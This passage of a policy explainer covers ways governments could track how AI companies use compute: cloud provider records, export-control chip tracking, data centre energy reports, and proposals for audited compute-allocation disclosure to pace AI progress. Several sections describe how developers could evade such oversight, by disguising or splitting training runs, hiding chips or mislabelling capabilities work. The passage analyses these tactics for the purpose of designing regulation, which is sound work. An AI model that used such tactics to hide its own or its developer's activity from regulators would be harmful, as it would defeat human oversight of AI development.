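Even a regulator that knew both a company's cluster capacity and the compute used to train its models could learn only a little about how the company divides its computing between uses. For example, a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. If the company released one model that year, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the regulator could account for just under a quarter of the total. The rest might have gone to customers, experiments, unreleased models or research agents. It could also be smaller than this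 estimate, because the real utilisation might have been below 40%.

California may go further. In autumn 2026, Newsom's government recommended giving the state power to limit how much compute a company can use for having AI do AI research. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that this is not yet law, but the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to carry out the recommendations. The legislature returns on 7 December. Unlike a threshold for a single model, this limit would depend on what the company uses its chips for, so the state would need to know at least part of how the company divides its compute among uses.

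Lawmakers would have to decide which compute counts toward the limit. Suppose an AI agent uses 5 units of compute to design a set of experiments, and the experiments use another 95. The company has used 5 units if the limit covers only the agent, and 100 if it also covers the experiments that the agent started. The narrower rule would be easier to follow, but it would leave out most of the compute that the agent controls. The broader rule would require a log of who or what started each job, and a way to handle experiments that an agent designed and a person then approved.

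## What can clouds, chip sellers and data centres report?

A developer's suppliers also have records of its compute. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents, a chipmaker knows where it shipped its chips, and a data centre operator knows how much electricity the site uses. A government could collect these records without relying on the developer's account. But suppliers usually know less than the developer about what the chips are being used for.

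### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers could help governments regulate AI, much as banks help them catch money launderers. They prefer the term "compute providers", which includes companies such as Meta that run data centres mainly for themselves. They propose four roles:

- Securers protect models, code and data from theft.
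- Record keepers store information about who used which chips and for how long.
- Verifiers check who a customer is and whether its work matches what it has declared.
- Enforcers limit or cut off compute when a customer breaks the rules.

Suppose a law required developers to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations. A provider could ask for proof of notification before providing access to enough chips for such a run. If the customer said it was training several smaller models instead, the provider could check whether the chips were all working on one job.

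In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have providers keep the records and give them to the government only when they suspected a violation or the law required it. This would limit the sensitive data the government holds, but the government would depend on providers to notice violations.

Providers already keep usage records and can close a customer's account, but the other roles are harder. Heim and colleagues think current security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a state. Providers also can't block one model while leaving the customer's other work running, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to find the model.

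### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers collect a lot of technical information for billing and maintenance:

| Information | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the customer | Name, billing address, payment card | Yes | Often |
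| For billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| About the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| About each machine | Activity of the chips and their memory | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| About the work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute from billing records alone. For example, 10,000 H100s can perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, even at their 8-bit peak. A provider that rented a customer that many chips for that long could rule out a 10^26-operation run on its own machines without knowing anything about the customer's work.

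For larger customers, the provider could make a better estimate from counters on the chips, which record how many instructions each chip has carried out. The total is still only an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have used the chips for several jobs.

Providers would have to choose carefully which customers to examine. Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. The hardware formula gives only about 38,000 when it uses the chip's peak 16-bit performance. A provider that examined only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could train a model with 10^26 operations in that time.

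A provider may also be able to tell what kind of work a customer is doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant speed. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on machine-level data identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job was using.

Heim and colleagues doubt that software for identifying training runs would be as accurate in a commercial data centre as it has been in studies, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were training runs that the law covered, software that was right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 jobs that the law didn't cover. Heim and colleagues therefore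 suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, and investigating when the declaration doesn't match the technical data.

None of this is likely to distinguish a developer's internal inference from its external inference, because the calculations are the same. The source of the network traffic might be a clue, but employees, like customers, often connect from outside the data centre.

### Hiding work from a provider

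A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could disguise a training run, for instance by slowing the chips down or changing how they exchange data. This would waste compute, which is a strong deterrent when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

It may be easier to split the work between providers. A developer could train a model partway on one cloud, save it, and continue on another, so that neither provider sees a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues argue that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part of a next-generation run below it, and few providers have enough chips.

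This works for a run of 10^27 operations with a threshold of 10^26. But a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 between two providers and stay below the threshold at each. Catching this would require providers to share information about their customers, which could raise antitrust problems, or a regulator to add up their reports.

Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem. Google and Meta would be checking themselves, and a cloud provider that has invested heavily in a customer may not want to report that customer. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers in such cases. They would also apply the same rules to chips that a company uses internally, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by saying it has no customers.

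### The US plan to identify foreign cloud customers

The US government has already tried to give clouds some of these duties. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Eight months later, BIS proposed quarterly reports from developers.

The proposed rule would have required cloud companies to run a formal customer identification programme, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). They would have had to find out who ultimately owned or controlled each account, and make sure foreign companies reselling their services did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

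The proposal covered far more than AI, applying to almost any service that let customers run their own software on rented computers. A small foreign business renting a server for its website would have had to prove its identity. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also said that the proposal didn't explain clearly enough what a compliant programme would look like, and that it didn't account for how little some providers know about their resellers' customers.

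BIS seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal that is not in force. The proposal rested on Trump's January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers using American clouds and on Biden's 2023 executive order. When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, the duty to report AI training lost its main basis.

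### Privacy

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse reports about cloud customers, or use them to watch people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. They also mention criticism that identifying every foreign customer would invade privacy, put customers off American clouds and do little to stop hackers.

To limit privacy concerns, one proposal would cover only customers that use enough compute to build or run the most advanced models. These customers are few, and nearly all are large companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, so they place fewer limits on information about companies. The cloud provider would record only basic facts, such as chip-hours, and wouldn't read the customer's data.

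This answers most of the objection on behalf of ordinary users, who would fall far below any such threshold. It does less for the companies above it, because a rival would learn a lot from the date on which a developer began using 100,000 chips for one job, even without seeing any code. Heim and colleagues put some hope in chips that can prove a fact about a job, such as which data set it used, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 has hardware for this, but when they wrote, nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use.

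Reporting customers abroad is also difficult. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because it thought the protections were too weak. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American cloud company could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

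### Tracking chips that leave the United States

Export licences are another source of records. A company that wants to ship controlled chips abroad has to tell BIS what it is sending, how many, to whom and for what purpose. The licence records the chips' intended location and holder at the time of the sale, but not whether somebody later moves or resells them.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, is supposed to fill this gap. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of checking that advanced chips sent abroad have not ended up in countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options, each of which would produce a different kind of record:

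| Method | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the site | Which chips are there on that day, and who runs the site | Nobody is looking between visits |
| Statement by the company | Where the holder says the chips are | It relies on the holder's honesty |
| Signal from the chip | Roughly where the chip is | It doesn't show who controls the chip |

For the signal, a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels about 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within that time can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This shows that the chip isn't in China, but not which building it is in.

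Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random, so an operator might be able to prepare for them. It also gives Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise inspections is a good one regardless of the legal details. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information that somebody has diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

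The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. The feasibility objection became harder to believe at the end of November, when Nvidia said that smaller AI cloud companies outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

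As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the measure will probably become law soon. It would apply only to chips sent abroad, so a developer that used only data centres in the United States would not appear in the records.

### Why location does not show use

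A chip can stay in its approved location and still be used by someone who wasn't allowed to buy it. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a customer in a restricted country who logs in and rents an American chip in an approved foreign data centre. An inspection, a signed statement and a location signal would all correctly show that the chip was in the right place.

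This was a common arrangement. As the United States tightened its export rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy those chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to get around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.

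The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for an H100 is its 8-bit peak in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by eight. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The rule therefore applies to customers with far less compute than the leading developers use. It also combines the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so a company can't stay under the threshold by renting 400 chips at each of two linked sites.

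National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the exporter should keep records of how the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says a data centre also needs permission if, after delivery, it starts giving restricted companies more than the threshold amount, even if it had no part in the original sale.

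Most of this information stays with the companies unless BIS asks for it, but suppliers report regularly on one group of shipments. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS detailed product information every month.

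The rule mostly applies regardless of what the customer does with the compute. The exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, which don't need a licence under the data centre rule if they generate nothing new and the exporter reports the arrangement. To use this exception, the exporter has to find out what the chips are for. In other cases, the records would show who was renting 5,000 chips but not whether that company was training a model or running a chatbot.

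The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise companies that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access that Congress hasn't passed. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Congress may soon make the law clearer for the future, because the AI Overwatch Act, which is also going into the defence bill, has its own provisions against Chinese companies using chips in foreign data centres.

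### Energy reports from data centres

Other governments collect information about data centres because of their electricity use. The EU requires owners and operators to report each year on any site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. According to Heim and colleagues, the reports cover installed power, energy consumption, data traffic, the amount of data stored and processed, temperature settings, waste heat and renewable energy. The public sees only totals across sites.

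Five hundred kilowatts is very little by AI standards. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment, it would power about 360 chips, which would take more than 22 years to perform 10^26 operations. The EU's reports should therefore include every site that matters for training large models, and many that have nothing to do with AI. The items that Heim and colleagues list don't include the number of AI chips, so readers of the reports can't tell a bank's servers from a training cluster of the same size.

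The US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), has been working on surveys of data centres. Its experience with cryptocurrency miners, who also run large computing sites, suggests that companies may resist. In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to demand figures on miners' electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and the EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The lawsuit challenged the use of the emergency procedure, so a survey that went through the usual public consultation would be less vulnerable to such a challenge.

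A statistical survey is also of limited use for regulating AI. If the EIA collects answers under US law on confidential statistics, it can publish totals that show, say, how fast electricity demand is growing in Virginia, but it can't give a company's answers to a regulator for enforcement. AI regulators would therefore learn nothing about any particular developer.

The AI Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 (H.R. 9183 in the House and S. 4727 in the Senate) uses a threshold of 50 megawatts, which is a hundred times the EU's and would leave out most ordinary data centres. Like the other bills before this Congress, it will lapse in early January unless it passes.

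Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then compare the two. For example, 10,000 busy H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, so if a site had imported that many but drew only 2 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be switched off, still in their boxes or somewhere else.

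### What 50 megawatts can do

Suppose a site uses 50 megawatts for H100s and their supporting equipment, again at 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 36,000 chips

At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, the time they would need to perform 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (36,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 7.0 × 10^6 seconds, or about 80 days

A developer using a site just above the bill's threshold could therefore take less than three months to train a model that California's law covers. That makes 50 megawatts a sensible starting point for finding large training runs, though a developer could train the same model at a smaller site over a longer period.

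If the 50 megawatts also power cooling and the rest of the building, the site would have between 21,000 and 32,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's range of 1.1 to 1.7 for this overhead. The run would then take about 90 to 140 days. But with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, 50 megawatts would do the work of roughly 60,000 H100s and finish the run in about 48 days. A fixed power threshold therefore allows more computation each time chips become more efficient.

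The site would use about 96,000 megawatt-hours in 80 days, but that total isn't enough to tell whether the site trained a model. It could use the same amount answering customers' questions, generating training data or running the developer's own research agents. Chips often draw less power when generating text than when training, but the operator may have more of them. For example, 36,000 chips training at 1.4 kilowatts each and 40,000 chips serving customers at 1.25 kilowatts each would both draw about 50 megawatts.

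A record of power use over time might be more informative. Training tends to draw steady power for weeks, with sudden drops when a run crashes, while a chatbot's power use is likely to rise and fall over its customers' day. Heim and colleagues think such patterns may help to separate training from inference. But a service with customers around the world would have a flatter pattern, and a developer can fill quiet hours with other work. If several companies share the site, the record would combine their power use, and the operator would need a separate meter for each tenant to tell them apart.

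## What would reporting of a company's whole compute look like?

An electricity meter can't distinguish the power a developer uses for research from the power it uses to serve customers, and no current law requires developers to separate the two. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Each company would regularly report how it had divided its whole compute among purposes, and an outside auditor would check the report.

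The group sees this as a step towards pacing, or deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that the letter was vague enough to cover many different policies. VCAD is an attempt to specify one of those tools.

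### What goes into the log

The most detailed plan for producing the report comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database covering every GPU-hour it uses. All entries would record the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What ran | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
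| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Links to the jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| External inference | The customer's key or login | Model and tokens | Transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The key of the person or program | Model and tokens | Transcript; whether the output feeds into training; links to R&D jobs it launched |
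| Monitoring (models that check other work for misuse) | The job's owner | Model and tokens | Transcript; links to the work it monitors |

For customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, which bars the company from storing transcripts, the company would log how much text a model wrote but not the text itself.

Companies probably record much of this already. Schedulers record each job's owner, chip type and times, and a company that charges by the token has to know which customer used which model. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute. Anthropic's records were good enough to calculate the share of compute used for safety during one week in July.

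The links between jobs would probably be new at most companies. Suppose an employee starts a research agent, which launches 40 experiments. An ordinary log might list 41 jobs under the employee's name without connecting them. With the links, someone could add up the compute used by the agent and its experiments, which California would need to know if it limited the compute for AI-run research.

Labeling each job's purpose would also take work. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, one R&D job uses 12,400 GPU-hours to run a program called "evals.py" on "rl-envs-v2". The job could be a safety evaluation or part of a training method, and only the people who ran it would know which.

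### From GPU-hours to percentages

The company would then convert its chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, because the conversion affects each use's share of the compute. If a company does research on 1,000 GB200s and serves customers on 1,000 H100s, each use takes half the GPU-hours. By Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 H100s per GB200, research takes 72% of the compute. A ratio that gave more weight to memory speed would produce a different split. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, so readers could at least see which one a company had used.

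Next, AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The category covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, data preparation, and the internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that many cases are unclear, but they think the exact boundary matters less than ensuring that a company can't get large capability gains from compute classified as everything else.

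The company would also estimate its idle compute, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that nobody has switched on. The result might look like this:

| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
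| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen made these numbers up to show the format. They count the second row as capabilities work, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. (They don't give the 1% separately, but the other figures imply it.)

The first column is close to what is known about Anthropic. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and internal use. The match with the column's 66% is partly a coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is a share of spending and includes safety research. OpenAI seems to have divided its compute about evenly in 2025, so its first column would look rather different.

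A rule based on these percentages would have to specify whether idle chips count. Leaving them out raises the 66% to 71%. Including them would let a company raise its limit by buying chips it doesn't use. With 100 units of compute and a 20% cap on capabilities work, a company could use 20 units for that work, but if it bought 50 units of old chips and left them switched off, it could use 30.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks that includes the method, the chip ratios, known mistakes and an estimated error rate. Reporting this often would show changes quickly, but the figures would also jump whenever a large training run started or stopped, so a cap would probably have to apply to an average over several months.

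### Safety work that also improves capabilities

A company with a cap on capabilities work has an incentive to label that work as something else. To discourage this, Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the draws were independent, a mislabelled project that used 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once. A project that used 1% would have a 26% chance, so a company could still hide many small ones.

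Dean and Larsen's broad definition also makes relabelling harder, but it could discourage some useful safety research. Suppose a new way of checking a model's reasoning catches more deception and makes the model slightly better at maths. The compute used for this research would count against the cap, so the company might prefer an experiment that did more for capabilities and nothing for safety. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules to prevent gaming without discouraging work that reduces risk, but in this case the two aims conflict.

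In August 2026 the same group had suggested a different solution in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published the results and code from its safety research, but wouldn't need to judge whether the research was really about safety. A company that used the safety research compute for capabilities work would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

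This gives companies a better incentive than a definition does, but researchers might avoid testing the company's best models because they would have to publish the code behind those models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions.

Serving customers can also hide capabilities work. A developer could pay another company to generate training data with the developer's own model, and the log would show an ordinary customer. The August proposal would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen would allow such training but count the compute as capabilities work. They also worry about research run on compute that the company doesn't list, and want each report to state that there is none.

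If safety research gets more compute, someone else must get less. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models whether to take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays more capable models, which customers also want. If those models would greatly improve customers' service, taking the compute from customers does less harm. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some from capabilities research too. Dean and Larsen's example follows neither approach, because it gives customers more compute as well.

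In Gan's main simulation, safety research that customers pay for in this way reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that fixing the safety share before anyone knows which safety methods work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

### A cap on shares doesn't cap amounts

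The world's total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, cuts capabilities work from 66% to 20%, and then grows at that rate:

- Before the cut: 66% × 100 = 66 units
- After the cut: 20% × 100 = 20 units
- A year later: 20% × 330 = 66 units

Within a year, the company is using as much compute for capabilities work as it did before the cut, without ever breaking the cap.

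Growth could cancel the cut sooner at the leading companies. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and its estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's about 5.7-fold. At those rates, cancelling the cut would take nine or ten months at OpenAI and about eight at Anthropic.

Growth may slow. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that OpenAI told investors Anthropic planned to go from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, though newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI also expects that the top companies may eventually use so much of the world's compute that their compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

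The cap would still set the company in the example back by about a year. After a year, it would be using 66 units for capabilities work, instead of the 218 it would use without the cap.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the proposal, similarly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, which growth of 3.3 times a year would cancel in about 15 months. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more lasting.

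A regulator could hold the company at 20 units by lowering the cap from 20% to about 6% after one year and 2% after two. Or it could limit the amount of compute directly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, a tax below the cap that rises with use, and a separate limit on the size of any one training run in case a company evades the other two.

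A cap on the amount of compute needs more information than Dean and Larsen's example contains, because percentages don't show how much compute the company has. Even a fixed amount of compute will produce better models over time as algorithms improve.

The AI Futures Project also objects that, in its models, most of the extra time from constant shares comes early, while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research.

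### Does every pacing plan need this?

Lifland, who made the case for VCAD a week before Dean and Larsen's plan appeared, argues that nearly every pacing plan depends on it. A company can break almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. An inspector therefore has to confirm both that the visible chips are doing what the company says and that there are no hidden ones. Lifland says this applies even to plans that only require safeguards, because a company without them has to stop some of its work, and somebody has to check that it did.

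Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under the pacing principle, the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains.

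These plans and the AI Futures Project's earlier ideas need quite different records:

| Plan | What an inspector has to check | Does it need a full division of compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | The finished model | No |
| Delay the next large training run | Every cluster big enough for it | No |
| Keep new models out of AI research for a time | Which model each internal job used | No, but it needs a complete log of internal inference |
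| Monitor all research agents | Whether a monitor covered each agent | No, but it needs a complete list of agents |
| Reserve 70% of compute for customers | Total compute and the customers' part | Only customers against everything else |
| Cap capabilities R&D | The purpose of every job | Yes |

Hidden chips are a small worry for anyone checking whether a company has delayed a training run. The company would need about 38,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and a cluster of that size would be hard to hide. Anthropic has postponed its next large training run from November to January, and an outsider could check this without knowing how much compute the company gives to customers.

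A waiting period for new models is much easier to break. At 10% utilisation, 100 H100s could run about a thousand research agents using a model with 100 billion active parameters. Those chips would be 0.01% of the compute of a company with a million H100s, so their use would not show up in a published percentage. To detect it, an inspector would need the log itself, with the model listed for every job.

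This type of rule can also raise the problem of classifying research again. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now keeps new models that advance the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, but exempts safety work. Someone therefore has to decide which jobs count as safety work.

Lifland partly anticipates these exceptions. He argues that even if a delay in training can be checked without VCAD, researchers could keep improving their algorithms during the delay. The improvements would accumulate until the next training run used them all at once, and in the meantime China or another rival could steal them.

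Lifland's argument is strong for long delays but fairly weak for Anthropic's six weeks. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, six weeks of research is equivalent to about 14% more training compute, which is minor. A year of research is equivalent to tripling training compute, so a long delay would lose much of its effect.

Lifland is right that most plans need a complete list of a company's chips and some way to see what the chips are doing. Fewer plans need a full breakdown of compute by purpose, and fewer still need that breakdown to be public. He says his confidence is medium and that public disclosure is less necessary than the verified records.

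OpenAI has suggested tracking progress through the models instead. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, it published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed that others do the same to help with pacing. This avoids having to sort jobs by purpose, but perplexity can only show how fast a company is moving. If it is moving too fast, somebody still has to restrict training, research or compute and check that the company complied.

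### Moving resources only when a threshold is passed

Dean and Larsen want to move compute away from capabilities work as soon as possible. The Institute for Progress would prepare now but act only if specific risks appeared. Under its plan, the government or industry would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes automation safer or society more resilient.

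Reporting of a company's whole compute could look much like the second column of Dean and Larsen's table, but it would apply only after a threshold had been passed. The think tank thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today. It hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could agree on a threshold, since those who expect slow progress would expect the rule never to apply.

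The plan needs records from before a company passes a threshold. Suppose a company passes one in June and reports in July that half its compute serves customers. Without knowing the share in May, nobody can tell whether the company moved any compute. The think tank does call for early transparency in the first of its 23 recommendations, which is that AI companies publicly share information about trends and risks in the automation of AI R&D. But that recommendation doesn't specifically ask for a full breakdown of compute use. Another is to fund a data centre where outsiders could verify everything that ran.

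Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry that governments will carry out pacing badly, and several of them are unsure whether it would do more good than harm. They therefore favour measures that do little harm if the risks turn out to be small, don't penalise cautious companies, and don't create a regulator that somebody could misuse. Requiring companies to keep a log would probably meet those conditions. A cap on capabilities R&D would be harder to justify until there was better evidence of the risk.

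### Who should see the figures?

Dean and Larsen want the public to see how companies divide their compute. Rivals can then check whether a company has slowed down, and may be more willing to slow down too if it has. Outsiders might also notice errors that the auditor missed. Chan and colleagues preferred that companies report confidentially to governments, so that competitors wouldn't see such figures.

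Publishing percentages would let outsiders estimate how much compute goes to each use, because they already have estimates of the totals. If Anthropic had reported 64% for capabilities R&D at the end of 2025, anyone could have multiplied that by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents and concluded that about 760,000 were being used to develop better models. Reports every two weeks would also let rivals see roughly when a large training run began and ended.

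The log would be far more sensitive than the report, because it would include the names of datasets and programs. A company would presumably show it only to people bound to secrecy. Even then, the company might not let them publish what they found, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

One compromise would be to give a regulator the full figures every two weeks and publish rounded percentages several months later. Rivals could learn immediately whether a company had stayed under its cap, which is most of what they need to know to trust it. The public would learn less, and later, and would depend on the regulator to act on the full figures. The delay may be too long if AI progress is accelerating, but companies would probably accept this more readily than publishing everything at once.

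### Objections from both sides

President Trump argues that strict rules could slow the United States down and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. The AI Futures Project thinks there is some room to slow down. It puts the US lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If that is right, a one-year delay would use up most or all of the lead. The group responds that the United States could speed up again if China got close, which would require measuring China's progress accurately and in time.

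Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's plan depends too much on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, a site that mocks Amodei's proposals, Le Pogam complains that the proposals do nothing to keep officials honest and let big companies write rules that only they can afford to follow.

A rule based on compute shares would leave officials less room for favouritism than one based on their view of a company's risks, because the same percentage would apply to every company. But it could still protect the largest companies from rivals with fewer chips. Under a 20% cap, OpenAI would have had about 350,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities work at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI about 123,000. The cap would have stopped SpaceXAI from catching up by putting more of its chips into that work.

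Others think pacing is too weak. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose one. A ban would also require records, at least of training runs, so that a regulator could check that nobody was building such a system in secret.

None of these objections is about disclosure alone. A government could require the reports without setting a cap, and learn from them whether one was needed.

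### Three legal routes

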